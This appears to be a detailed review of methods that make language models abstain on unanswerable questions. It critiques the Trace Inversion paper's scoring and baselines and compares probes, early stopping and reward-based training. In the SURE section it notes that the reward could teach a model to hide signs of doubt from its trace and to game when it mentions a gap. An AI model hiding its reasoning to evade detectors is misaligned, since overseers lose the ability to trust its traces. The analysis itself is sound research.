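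### The datasets

The researchers arranged the datasets in three groups and took at most 3,500 questions from each dataset.

| Group | Dataset | Task | Includes unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and knowledge | MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | No |
| | GSM-MC | Solve GSM8K word problems, as multiple choice | No |
| | UMWP | Solve word problems, some altered to have no answer | Yes |
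| Comprehension | Knowledge Crosswords | Fill the gaps in a network of related facts | No |
| | HellaSwag | Choose how an everyday scene continues | No |
| | Quail | Answer questions about a passage | Yes |
| Biases and safety | Misconceptions | Tell popular misconceptions from the truth | No |
| | Propaganda | Identify which of 23 persuasion tactics a news article uses | No |
| | BBQ | Answer questions that invite stereotypes | Yes |

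Comparing the rebuilt question with the original should help least on the six datasets where every question has an answer, so good results there would be more surprising than on UMWP, Quail and BBQ.

### The models and settings

The method was designed for reasoning models, but only two of the four models tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b, are reasoning models. Half of the results are for phi-4 and Qwen2.5-32B, which lack reasoning training. All four are open models from 2024 and 2025.

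The limit of 1,024 new tokens per response probably matters more for some datasets than others. *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how reasoning leads to biased answers, found that gpt-oss-120b's traces averaged 86 tokens on a set of questions that included BBQ. That was at medium effort, the setting that Gourabathina and colleagues used, so the limit should seldom cut off this model's BBQ traces. Mathematics problems usually need more tokens.

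Each score is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The temperature was only 0.1, so the runs will have produced mostly the same answers, and averaging them does little to show how the scores would change with other questions. The paper gives no margins of error, but for a score near 0.8 on 3,500 questions, the margin is about 1.3 points either way.

### The five baselines

- Token probability (PROBS) calculates confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer.
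- Ask for calibration (ASKCALI) has the model give its best guess and then the probability that the guess is correct.
- Self-reflection (REFLECT) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false.
- COOPERATE has the model review its answer against background passages that it writes itself.
- COMPETE tests whether the model changes its answer after reading a passage in support of a different one.

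COOPERATE and COMPETE come from Feng and colleagues.

The results leave out two useful comparisons. The first is abstaining when too few of several sampled solutions agree, which did better than always answering in a test by Feng and colleagues. The second is InterrogateLLM, a method by Yehuda and colleagues that rebuilds the question from the answer rather than from the reasoning trace. Including it would have shown how much the trace adds.

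### The main results

The table gives each model's average over the nine datasets, next to the baseline with the highest average.

| Model | Abstain Accuracy, Trace Inversion | Abstain Accuracy, best baseline | Reliable Accuracy, Trace Inversion | Reliable Accuracy, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.707 | 0.519 | 0.730 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.738 | 0.624 | 0.785 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.733 | 0.604 | 0.790 | 0.650 |
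| gpt-oss-120b | 0.751 | 0.648 | 0.807 | 0.707 |

Two of these figures differ from the paper's main results table, which has 0.702 for phi-4 and 0.762 for gpt-oss-120b. Two group averages in that table don't match their entries. The three comprehension scores for gpt-oss-120b are 0.585, 0.814 and 0.640, which average 0.680, but the table has 0.712. For phi-4, the bias and safety scores average 0.658, not 0.643. A later table has the correct values. The two errors nearly cancel out, so the average over all four models hardly changes.

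The headline gain of 8.7% is in percentage points and is Trace Inversion's improvement over the best baseline for each dataset and model. This is a demanding standard because no single baseline was best everywhere.

Some of the 33 wins are so small that another sample of questions could easily reverse them. With gpt-oss-120b, Trace Inversion beat the best baseline by 0.851 to 0.847 on GSM-MC and by 0.814 to 0.812 on HellaSwag. With Qwen2.5-32B, it won by 0.670 to 0.667 on Misconceptions.

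Trace Inversion also had the highest Reliable Accuracy in 31 of the 36 combinations, but the paper doesn't report what share of the questions it answered. A method can have high Reliable Accuracy and still withhold many correct answers. With Qwen2.5-32B on UMWP, 99.9% of the answers Trace Inversion gave were correct, but its Abstain Accuracy was only 0.788. It therefore made the wrong decision on about 21% of the questions, nearly always by withholding a correct answer.

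### The three losses

Trace Inversion scored lower than a baseline on MMLU with Qwen2.5-32B and on Knowledge Crosswords with both reasoning models. On MMLU it scored 0.719, against 0.741 for token probability. On Knowledge Crosswords with DeepSeek's model, it scored 0.616, against 0.653 for token probability. The gap was largest on Knowledge Crosswords with gpt-oss-120b, where Trace Inversion scored 0.585 and COOPERATE scored 0.704.

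In all three cases, Trace Inversion still had the highest Reliable Accuracy. If the answers being judged were about equally good, it must have answered fewer questions than the baselines that beat it, so it lost because it withheld too many correct answers. Knowledge Crosswords may make this more likely, because a trace might reach the right answer using only some of a question's factual constraints, and the rebuilt question would then lack the rest.

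The majority vote sometimes hurt the results. With gpt-oss-120b on Knowledge Crosswords, the groundedness check alone scored 0.767, which would have beaten COOPERATE. With Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU, the embedding check alone scored 0.855, well above token probability.

### Which of the three checks did the work

Gourabathina and colleagues also scored each check separately. These are averages over the four models:

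| Check | Mathematics and knowledge | Comprehension | Biases and safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.842 | 0.620 | 0.596 | 0.686 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.597 | 0.694 |
| Groundedness | 0.662 | 0.685 | 0.752 | 0.704 |
| Majority vote | 0.807 | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.732 |

(The groundedness check's three group scores actually average 0.700, slightly below the overall figure in the paper.)

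The vote has the best overall score, but a different single check beats it in each group. Using the best check for each group would give an average of 0.776, though that figure is optimistic because it relies on knowing the results in advance. Still, a developer who needs a detector for one kind of question should test the checks separately before combining them. With phi-4 and DeepSeek's model, the vote did worse on BBQ than each of its three checks. This can happen when only one check is right on many questions and the other two outvote it.

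The embedding check averaged 0.839 on UMWP and did just as well on GSM-MC (0.841) and MMLU (0.848), where there were no missing details for a model to make up. The researchers attribute the check's success in mathematics to models making up the missing details in unanswerable problems, which changes the embedding a lot. If that were the main reason, the check should have done best on UMWP. It may have been detecting something else, such as muddled or unfinished traces. Or it may have flagged few answers on datasets where the models were mostly right, in which case its score would largely reflect their accuracy.

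The groundedness check averaged only 0.556 on UMWP, its lowest score on any of the nine datasets, compared with 0.790 on BBQ. This is puzzling because the check looks for details that the original question doesn't support, so it should easily detect the invented quantities in UMWP. Perhaps a model trained to check factual claims doesn't treat a number in a question as a claim.

That check also gives Trace Inversion an advantage that no baseline had, because it uses Granite Guardian, a separate model trained to detect unsupported text. The researchers could have measured this advantage by giving it only the original question and the model's answer.

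### Unanswerable questions

All the methods scored lower on the datasets with unanswerable questions than on the others in the same group, but Trace Inversion's score dropped the least. The table shows the drop in points, averaged over the four models.

| Dataset with unanswerable questions | Trace Inversion | Average of the five baselines |
|---|---|---|
| UMWP | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Quail | 5.2 | 20.5 |
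| BBQ | 6.8 | 16.0 |

Its lead was also larger on these datasets. With Qwen2.5-32B, it beat the best baseline by an average of 17.7 points on UMWP, Quail and BBQ, and by 5.4 points on the other six. With phi-4, the leads were 19.8 and 7.5 points. This difference is expected if models often answer a changed question when the original has no answer, and it is the paper's best evidence that the idea behind the method is right.

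But the baselines did so badly on BBQ that the scoring there needs checking. Tossing a coin to decide whether to abstain gives an Abstain Accuracy of 0.5 on average, however accurate the model is. All 20 baseline scores on BBQ (five methods with four models each) were below 0.5. ASKCALI scored 0.299 with phi-4, so reversing all its decisions would have scored 0.701, compared with 0.614 for Trace Inversion.

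Scores this low are especially odd for PROBS and ASKCALI, because the researchers chose both methods' thresholds to minimise errors on held-out questions. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. The lowest means answering nearly every question and the highest means abstaining on nearly every question, and one of those two policies must score at least 0.5. A tuned method should therefore score at least about 0.5 on new questions of the same kind.

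One possible cause is that the researchers scored "cannot be determined" differently in tuning and testing. When choosing thresholds, they counted any answer that matched the reference as correct, which could include this one. In the test, they may have counted every BBQ question with missing context as a case for abstention, so that accepting the same answer was a mistake. Under that scoring, if half of the questions lack context and a model gets 90% of the others right, answering everything would score only 0.45, even if the model chose "cannot be determined" every time it should.

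If this happened, some of the baselines' drop on BBQ comes from the labels rather than from a failure to detect unanswerable questions. Separate scores for the questions with and without enough context would show whether it did.

### Comparing the scores with never abstaining

The missing always-answer baseline is easiest to estimate on MMLU, because all four models have published accuracies on it. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives 84.8% for phi-4. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 83.3% for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured 82.2% for DeepSeek's model in *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 88.0% for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort.

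| Model | Always answering, at published accuracy | Trace Inversion | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 0.848 | 0.712 | 0.578 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.833 | 0.719 | 0.741 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.822 | 0.915 | 0.849 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.788 |

At these accuracies, never abstaining would beat Trace Inversion by 14 points on phi-4 and 11 on Qwen2.5-32B. The two would roughly tie on gpt-oss-120b, and Trace Inversion would win by 9 points on DeepSeek's model. Never abstaining also looks better for Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag, where the base model's published accuracy is 85.2% and Trace Inversion scored 0.712.

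These comparisons are rough because accuracy depends on how a test is run. Zhao and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per response, 32 times as many as Gourabathina and colleagues did. Abdin and colleagues measured 66.3% for Llama 3.3 on a mathematics test where its developer, Meta, reports 77%, and they suggest that strict formatting requirements may explain the gap. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists an MMLU score of only 66 for gpt-oss-120b, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. The paper averages its own results with published ones, so its own score may have been even lower.

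### Working out the models' accuracy in the test

The paper's own scores put limits on how accurate the models were. The formula that gave COMPETE's share of questions answered can be rearranged to give accuracy, where c is that share, A is Abstain Accuracy and R is Reliable Accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − A + c(2R − 1)

The paper doesn't report c, but it must be between 0 and 1. For token probability with phi-4 on MMLU, A is 0.477 and R is 0.545, so phi-4's accuracy was between 52.3% and 61.3%. The same calculation with COMPETE's scores gives a range of 42.2% to 55.2%. If both methods were applied to the same answers, phi-4 got between 52% and 55% of them right, about 30 points below its published accuracy.

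A similar calculation works for Trace Inversion with gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, where A is 0.885 and R is 0.854. The method made the wrong decision on 11.5% of the questions. Those decisions include all its wrong answers, which made up 14.6% of the answers it gave, so it answered at most 0.115/0.146, or 79%, of the questions. With c at 0.79, the formula gives an accuracy of about 67%, which is the highest value the two scores allow and 21 points below the figure in the model card.

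Phi-4's Trace Inversion scores are possible only if its accuracy is at most 75%, again well below the published accuracy. The other two models' scores are consistent with their published accuracies.

If gpt-oss-120b got at most 67% right in this experiment, always answering would have scored at most 0.67, so Trace Inversion's 0.885 was a large improvement. But the model was performing far below its usual level. At its published accuracy it would make far fewer mistakes, so always answering would be much harder to beat.

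It is unclear why the accuracy was so low. The token limit may have contributed in the Trace Inversion runs, since a model that runs out of tokens never states its final answer. The researchers counted few responses as unreadable, but their rules also accepted an isolated option letter, so a program following them could take a letter from the middle of an unfinished trace and record it as the answer. That answer would often be wrong, and the question rebuilt from half a trace would often be poor. Trace Inversion would then appear to detect a wrong answer when it had only detected that the model ran out of tokens. Checking whether the response had finished would detect the same thing with almost no computation.

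The limit is less likely to explain phi-4's low accuracy under the baselines, because their prompts had no instruction to answer step by step. Some of the printed scores may also be wrong, as some of the averages are.

### The token-probability formula

The printed formula for token probability doesn't measure confidence properly. At each position in the answer, it averages the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities, then averages the results over the L positions:

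p = (1/L) × Σₜ [(1/5) × Σⱼ log Pₜ(j)]

Here Pₜ(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token at position t. For a one-token answer, if the model gives each of five options a probability of 0.2, the average logarithm is −1.61. If it gives one option 0.96 and the other four 0.01 each, the average is −3.69. The formula therefore gives the even split a higher confidence score than the near-certain answer. The four unlikely alternatives pull the average down, although a near-certain answer should leave the alternatives with low probabilities.

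The formula also doesn't fit the thresholds. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every score would fall below even the lowest threshold, 0.01, and the method would always abstain. Calculating Reliable Accuracy requires some answers, and the paper reports it for every dataset, so the experiment can't have followed the printed description exactly.

Converting the averages back into probabilities would make them fit the thresholds but keep the wrong order, with 0.20 for the uncertain model and 0.025 for the certain one. The usual method uses only the token the model generated, and gives −1.61 for the uncertain model and −0.04 for the certain one. The code may well do this, in which case the formula is only a misprint. Anyone relying on this baseline would need to check the code before concluding that the experiment was faulty.

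If the token-probability score is faulty, that would not explain most of the results, because it never had the best average of the five baselines. It did come within 0.001 of the best average for DeepSeek's model. But a corrected version might do better, and the existing one already beat Trace Inversion on MMLU with Qwen2.5-32B.

### Baselines with step-by-step reasoning

The main comparison tested the baselines on answers to the plain question, but tested Trace Inversion on answers that came with written reasoning. The two sets of answers may differ in accuracy, which would affect Abstain Accuracy even if the methods detect errors equally well.

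Gourabathina and colleagues therefore ran the baselines again with a prompt that asked for numbered steps and a final answer. All five did worse on average. The paper reports an average drop of 2.6 points, but its detailed results imply about 5. For example, its summary table lists an average of 0.533 for token probability with the new prompt, but the scores for the four models (0.414, 0.479, 0.528 and 0.539) average 0.490.

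With either figure, the choice of prompt doesn't explain Trace Inversion's lead. The lead grows to between 16 and 22 points, depending on the model, against the best baseline with step-by-step reasoning, so the main comparison was more favorable to the baselines.

The second test still doesn't show why the baselines got worse. On GSM-MC with Qwen2.5-32B, the token-probability baseline's score fell from 0.711 to 0.577. Writing out the steps normally helps with word problems, so the drop could mean that the model's confidence became a worse predictor of whether its answer was right, or that the token limit cut off some solutions. Reporting the model's accuracy under both prompts would distinguish between these explanations. A cleaner design would have every method judge the same trace and answer for each question.

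### Replication

There seems to be no independent replication yet, so the evidence comes from one team and one set of runs, on models much less capable than the best current ones.

The researchers could use the saved responses to remove much of the uncertainty without running the models again. They could calculate each model's accuracy, report the share of questions each method answered, and rescore BBQ under a single rule. They could also leave out every response that reached the token limit and see how much of the lead remains.

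## Other ways to use the trace: stopping early and training models to abstain

Trace Inversion acts only after the model has finished reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* sorts abstention methods by whether the decision to abstain comes before, during or after the response. Several recent methods intervene during reasoning, and others train the model to stop by itself.

### Interrupting the model

Liu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models often show signs of recognising an unanswerable question before answering it anyway, built a method to turn those signs into abstentions:

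1. It splits the trace into segments as the model writes, for example at the word "wait".
2. At the end of each segment, a linear probe reads the model's activations and estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable.
3. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the method inserts an instruction into the trace. The instruction warns that information may be missing, forbids unstated assumptions, and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on a missing value.
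4. An early-exit step keeps the model from reasoning much further.

The model can still answer if the probe has raised a false alarm, whereas a false alarm in Trace Inversion withholds the answer.

The researchers tested the method on Song and colleagues' altered competition problems (SUM) and on the easier word problems in UMWP. Each cell shows the result without the method, then with it.

| Model | SUM, abstention | SUM, accuracy on answerable | UMWP, abstention | UMWP, accuracy on answerable |
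|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

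Abstention rose in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 2.5 points. Most of the new abstentions came with a sound explanation. On SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B correctly explained what was wrong with 53% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14%.

The probe's threshold was 0.6 on SUM and 0.5 on UMWP. A deployed system would need one threshold for all problems, because the kind of problem wouldn't be known in advance.

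### Why stopping early is not enough

Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others that stop reasoning early. Dynasor-CoT prompts the model for interim answers and stops when it gets the same one three times in a row. DEER stops when the model's confidence in an interim answer exceeds 0.95. Both were meant to save tokens on answerable questions, but they can also stop at "I don't know".

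On SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 60.9% of unanswerable problems with the probe method, compared with 35.9% with Dynasor-CoT and 24.3% with DEER. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which abstained on 75.3% with the probe method, 65.6% with Dynasor-CoT and 63.4% with DEER. For Qwen3-8B, Dynasor-CoT and DEER averaged 1,710 and 1,902 tokens on unanswerable problems, fewer than the 2,912 for the probe method and 4,411 with no intervention.

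Their weakness is that they stop just as readily at an invented answer. A model that has settled on a 5-metre ladder may give the same result three times with high confidence. Removing parts of the probe method shows the same problem. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on unanswerable SUM problems:

| Version | Abstained | Invented a detail | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
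| Early exit only | 43.5% | 35.2% | 21.3% |
| Instruction only | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| Both | 73.9% | 14.8% | 11.3% |

Early exit on its own turned some endless traces into abstentions and others into made-up answers. The instruction reduced both kinds of failure.

Some models may not need the probe. The researchers also tried inserting the instruction whenever the model gave "I don't know" as an interim answer, which doesn't require access to activations. With this trigger, Qwen3-14B abstained on 74.3% of SUM and 92.0% of UMWP, close to the 78.2% and 92.7% it reached with the probe. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did much worse on SUM, abstaining 41.6% of the time compared with 73.9% with the probe. This method still requires pausing the model and writing into its trace, which users of commercial models usually can't do.

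The probe did less well in a later test by Tsvilodub and colleagues, who trained one for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and tried the method on a more varied set of 1,000 questions. With the method, the model's abstention accuracy was 0.792, no better than the 0.794 it scored without it, and the model declined a third of the questions it should have answered. Their prompt already told the model to stop at once if it noticed missing information, so the instruction the method inserts may have added little. They also trained the probe on 2,000 questions, half as many as in the original study. The method's large gains may therefore depend on a weak starting prompt or a narrow range of questions.

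### Counting doubt and estimating the odds

A simpler signal is the model's own expressions of doubt, although models also express doubt about answerable questions. To account for this, *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), as described in *SOMA* (2026), tracks how often uncertainty words appear and stops the model when a statistical test shows they are more frequent than in traces for answerable questions. The method doesn't specify what should happen next, so *SOMA* has the model refuse.

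This needs only the text of the trace, but it would miss cases where the model assumes a weight of 20 kg without flagging the assumption. Trace Inversion might catch those.

*Knowing When to Quit* deals with well-posed problems that are too hard for the model. It treats abstaining as an action with a fixed reward, and the model stops when the expected value of continuing falls below that reward. In the simplest case, if a right answer is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0.3, the model should quit once its chance of success drops below 30%. Raising the reward for abstaining makes the model quit sooner and saves more computation. The paper proves that this rule beats natural alternatives under general conditions and tests it on mathematical problems. The rule may not help when the user has left out a necessary detail, because a model that invents the detail may expect to succeed.

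### Penalising reasoning after the gap

Training can make an interruption unnecessary. Tsvilodub and colleagues had found that models often mention missing information early in the trace and then carry on, so they designed a reward that penalises the rest of the trace. They call it SURE, for Sufficiency-aware Reasoning Efficiency:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × e

e = (n − k) / n

Here, acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. The trace has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to state that information is missing. A separate language model finds that sentence. If no such sentence appears in the first 1,000 tokens, e is 0.

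For example, these are the rewards for three traces:

| Trace | e | Reward if the outcome is right | Reward if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes a gap in sentence 5, ends after sentence 6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Notes a gap in sentence 5, ends after sentence 20 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Never notes a gap | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A justified abstention always gets a reward above 0.5, so it scores higher than a wrong answer however long the trace is. But a model that guesses anyway gets a higher reward if its trace never mentions the gap. The reward could therefore train a model to leave signs of doubt out of its traces, which would weaken any detector that looks for them.

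Tsvilodub and colleagues point out a related loophole in which a model could raise its reward by mentioning the gap later. This doesn't seem to have happened. The traces became shorter, and the first mention stayed at about the same point or moved earlier.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a set of questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. They compared SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that also subtracts 0.0001 for each token beyond a minimum length.

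| Reward | Average tokens, unanswerable | Average tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy alone | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

SURE shortened the traces by 44% on average. The paper's abstract reports an average gain in abstention of 14.7%, while the main text reports a 0.175 rise in recall, which may be an average over all three rewards.

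The gain doesn't depend on SURE's penalty. On the AbstentionBench questions that were neither subjective nor based on a false premise, the 4-billion-parameter models' recall rose from 0.69 to 0.77 with SURE and to 0.85 with the accuracy-only reward. On the subjective and false-premise questions, it rose from 0.46 to 0.61 with SURE and to 0.73 with the accuracy-only reward. Most of the improvement probably comes from giving credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions, which had also worked for Song and colleagues. SURE's advantages are shorter traces and, on AbstentionBench, better accuracy on answerable questions than either of the other rewards.

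The amount of training also matters. On questions based on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B answered 95.4% of the answerable ones correctly after 20 steps of SURE training but only 76.2% after 200 steps, and its abstention recall fell from 76.6% to 72.6%. The drop in accuracy is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 3 points, so the two versions may not have been scored the same way. Even so, these results are a reason to save and test early versions of any model trained with this reward.

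SURE did better than the probe on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Its abstention accuracy was 0.834, compared with 0.792 for the probe, and it wrongly declined 18.4% of answerable questions, compared with 33.3% for the probe.

### Judging the question before solving it

SURE lets the model notice a gap at any point. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to decide at the start whether it can answer. In their method, judge-then-solve, the model begins every trace with a short block in which it lists what the question provides, checks whether that is enough, and concludes either "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it concludes "unanswerable", it must end the trace there and explain why.

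In one of their examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices are left. In the opening block, the model notes that the total number of slices is missing, and it declines to answer.

The model first learns this format from 1,091 examples written by GPT-5.2. Reinforcement learning then uses a reward with four parts:

- **Format:** 1 point for following the required structure.
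- **Consistency:** 1 point if the final reply matches the opening judgement.
- **Task:** 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, −1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and 0 for any other wrong response. This part applies only if the response has earned the format and consistency points.
- **Length:** up to 0.1 points either way, for failed responses only. It favors shorter traces when the model should have abstained and longer ones when it got an answerable question wrong.

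The task reward penalizes needless abstentions, which the training by Song and colleagues did not, so the model needs to be more certain that a problem is unanswerable before it abstains. Suppose the model would solve a problem half the time if it were answerable, and let q be the chance that the problem is unanswerable. Under Song and colleagues' rule, abstaining earns more on average than answering once q exceeds about 33%. Under the task reward, abstaining earns q − (1 − q) on average and answering earns 0.5 × (1 − q), so q has to exceed 60%.

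Gu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, mainly on mathematics, and tested them on similar problems and on four parts of AbstentionBench, which covered subjects including history and medicine. They compared the method with a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first, and with reinforcement learning that used only the task reward. "Noticed" is the share of unanswerable questions for which a language model judged that the response had identified the missing information.

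| Model and method | Unanswerable: noticed | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: average tokens | Answerable: answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unaltered | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 100.0% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 1,765 | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| With judge-then-solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
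| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, unaltered | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| With plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1,200 | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| With judge-then-solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 94.7% | 93.4% |

(The paper's text gives 77.8% instead of 69.4% for how often Qwen noticed the gap after plain reinforcement learning.)

The unaltered models abstained on only about 40% of the questions where they had noticed a gap. With judge-then-solve, they abstained on more than 99%, partly because the method requires a model that has concluded "unanswerable" to abstain. The method is still limited by how often the model notices a gap. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-14B made it notice gaps far more often than prompting did. For Qwen3, prompting worked nearly as well as training, and the model still missed more than a quarter of the unanswerable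 questions.

Gu and colleagues describe the loss on answerable questions as mild, but combining the last two columns makes it look larger. The correctness figures seem to cover only the questions a model answered, since one intermediate version had a correct rate of 89.0% but answered only 76.8% of the questions. If so, the share of all answerable questions answered correctly fell from about 92% to 80% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from about 98% to 88% for Qwen3.

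Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of users' questions are unanswerable. If a justified abstention is worth as much as a right answer, judge-then-solve beats the unaltered models when more than about one question in seven is unanswerable. It beats the prompt when more than about 19% are unanswerable for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and about 40% for Qwen3. A medical service might reasonably value a justified abstention much more than a right answer. The shorter traces also save computation. Each model was trained only once, so another run might give different results.

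Trace Inversion could serve as a second check on questions that the model wrongly classifies as answerable. The model that rebuilds the question should receive only the reasoning after the opening block, so that it can't copy the block's summary of the question.

A good abstention should also tell the user what to supply. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang propose a reward that depends partly on whether the model's explanation identifies the missing information. For the prednisone question, a model would have to say that the dog's weight is missing, not just give a generic refusal.

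### Training for accuracy and deciding afterwards

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues questioned whether models need to learn to abstain. Their method, TAPS, first trains the model only to answer correctly, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. It then uses a separate confidence estimate to determine whether to withhold each answer.

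They compared TAPS with three methods that teach the model itself to abstain:

- R-Tuning uses no reward. It trains the model on examples that give the right answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the model originally got the question right.
- TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining, which was −0.5, 0 or 0.5 in these tests.
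- UCPO has the same three outcomes but adjusts the credit for abstaining during training.

Each of these produces a model with a fixed coverage, so the researchers chose a threshold at which TAPS answered the same share of questions, then compared error rates. The table shows averages over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The confidence estimate comes from a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right.

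| Compared method | Its error rate | Confidence threshold without accuracy training | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, 0 for abstaining | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Coverage differs between rows, so only figures in the same row can be compared. TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL's three versions in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage came from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where TAPS's error rate was 5 points lower on average. TruthRL did slightly better on the two instruction-tuned models.

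### Better answers or better abstentions

Zhang and colleagues also worked out why training a model to abstain reduces errors. If r₀ is the original error rate and c is coverage, the error rate among the answers given is:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that became right, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

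Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it withholds 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong. G_dis is 0.8, and 16 of the 70 remaining answers are wrong, an error rate of 23%. If training also corrects 7 of those 16, G_ans is 0.1 and the error rate falls to 13%, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

This is roughly what happened with TruthRL. Its G_dis averaged 84.3%, almost the same as the 84.6% from applying semantic entropy to the untrained model. Its remaining advantage came from better answers. Comparing a trained model only with the original could therefore make better knowledge look like better abstention.

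TAPS also lets a developer change coverage by moving the threshold. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases, and each setting required a new training run.

These results cover only questions with known answers. The accuracy reward in TAPS penalizes every abstention, so it could make the model more likely to guess on unanswerable questions. The confidence threshold might not catch those guesses, because Wagner found that confidence does little to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A system built on TAPS would probably need a separate check for missing information, such as a probe or Trace Inversion.

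### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Labelled data | Extra computation | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Inversion | Text of the trace | Questions with known answers, to set the similarity threshold | Two model calls and one run of Granite Guardian per question | Errors where the trace reveals a changed question |
| Probe and instruction, from Liu and colleagues | Activations, and control over the trace | 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems | A small probe, often offset by shorter traces | Answers to unanswerable questions like those in training |
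| *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* | Text of the trace as it appears, and the ability to stop the model | Answerable questions, to measure the normal amount of doubt | Very little | Answers to questions that make the model express unusual doubt |
| SURE, from Tsvilodub and colleagues | Weights | Answerable and unanswerable questions, with answers | 45 to 648 GPU-hours of training, then shorter traces | Answers given despite missing information |
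| Judge-then-solve, from Gu and colleagues | Weights | 1,091 example traces, plus labelled problems | About 8 hours of training on eight GPUs, then shorter traces | Answers given despite a gap the model can notice at the start |
| TAPS, from Zhang and colleagues | Weights, and activations if it uses a probe | 5,000 to 10,000 questions with answers per dataset | Training, then a small probe or ten extra samples per question | Low-confidence wrong answers to answerable questions |

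Trace Inversion is the most practical of the six methods for a model available only through a provider's interface, provided the interface returns the full trace. A developer who controls the weights has better options for questions with missing information, because training prevents the wasted reasoning as well as the wrong answer. None of the methods reliably catches a confident factual mistake in a trace that stays on the user's question.

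All six methods have not been ranked on a common test. *SOMA* comes closest, comparing the probe method, statistical early stopping and the AbstentionBench system prompt in one evaluation. It sets the probe's threshold on separate calibration questions. The only direct comparison of SURE with the probe used a single small model.

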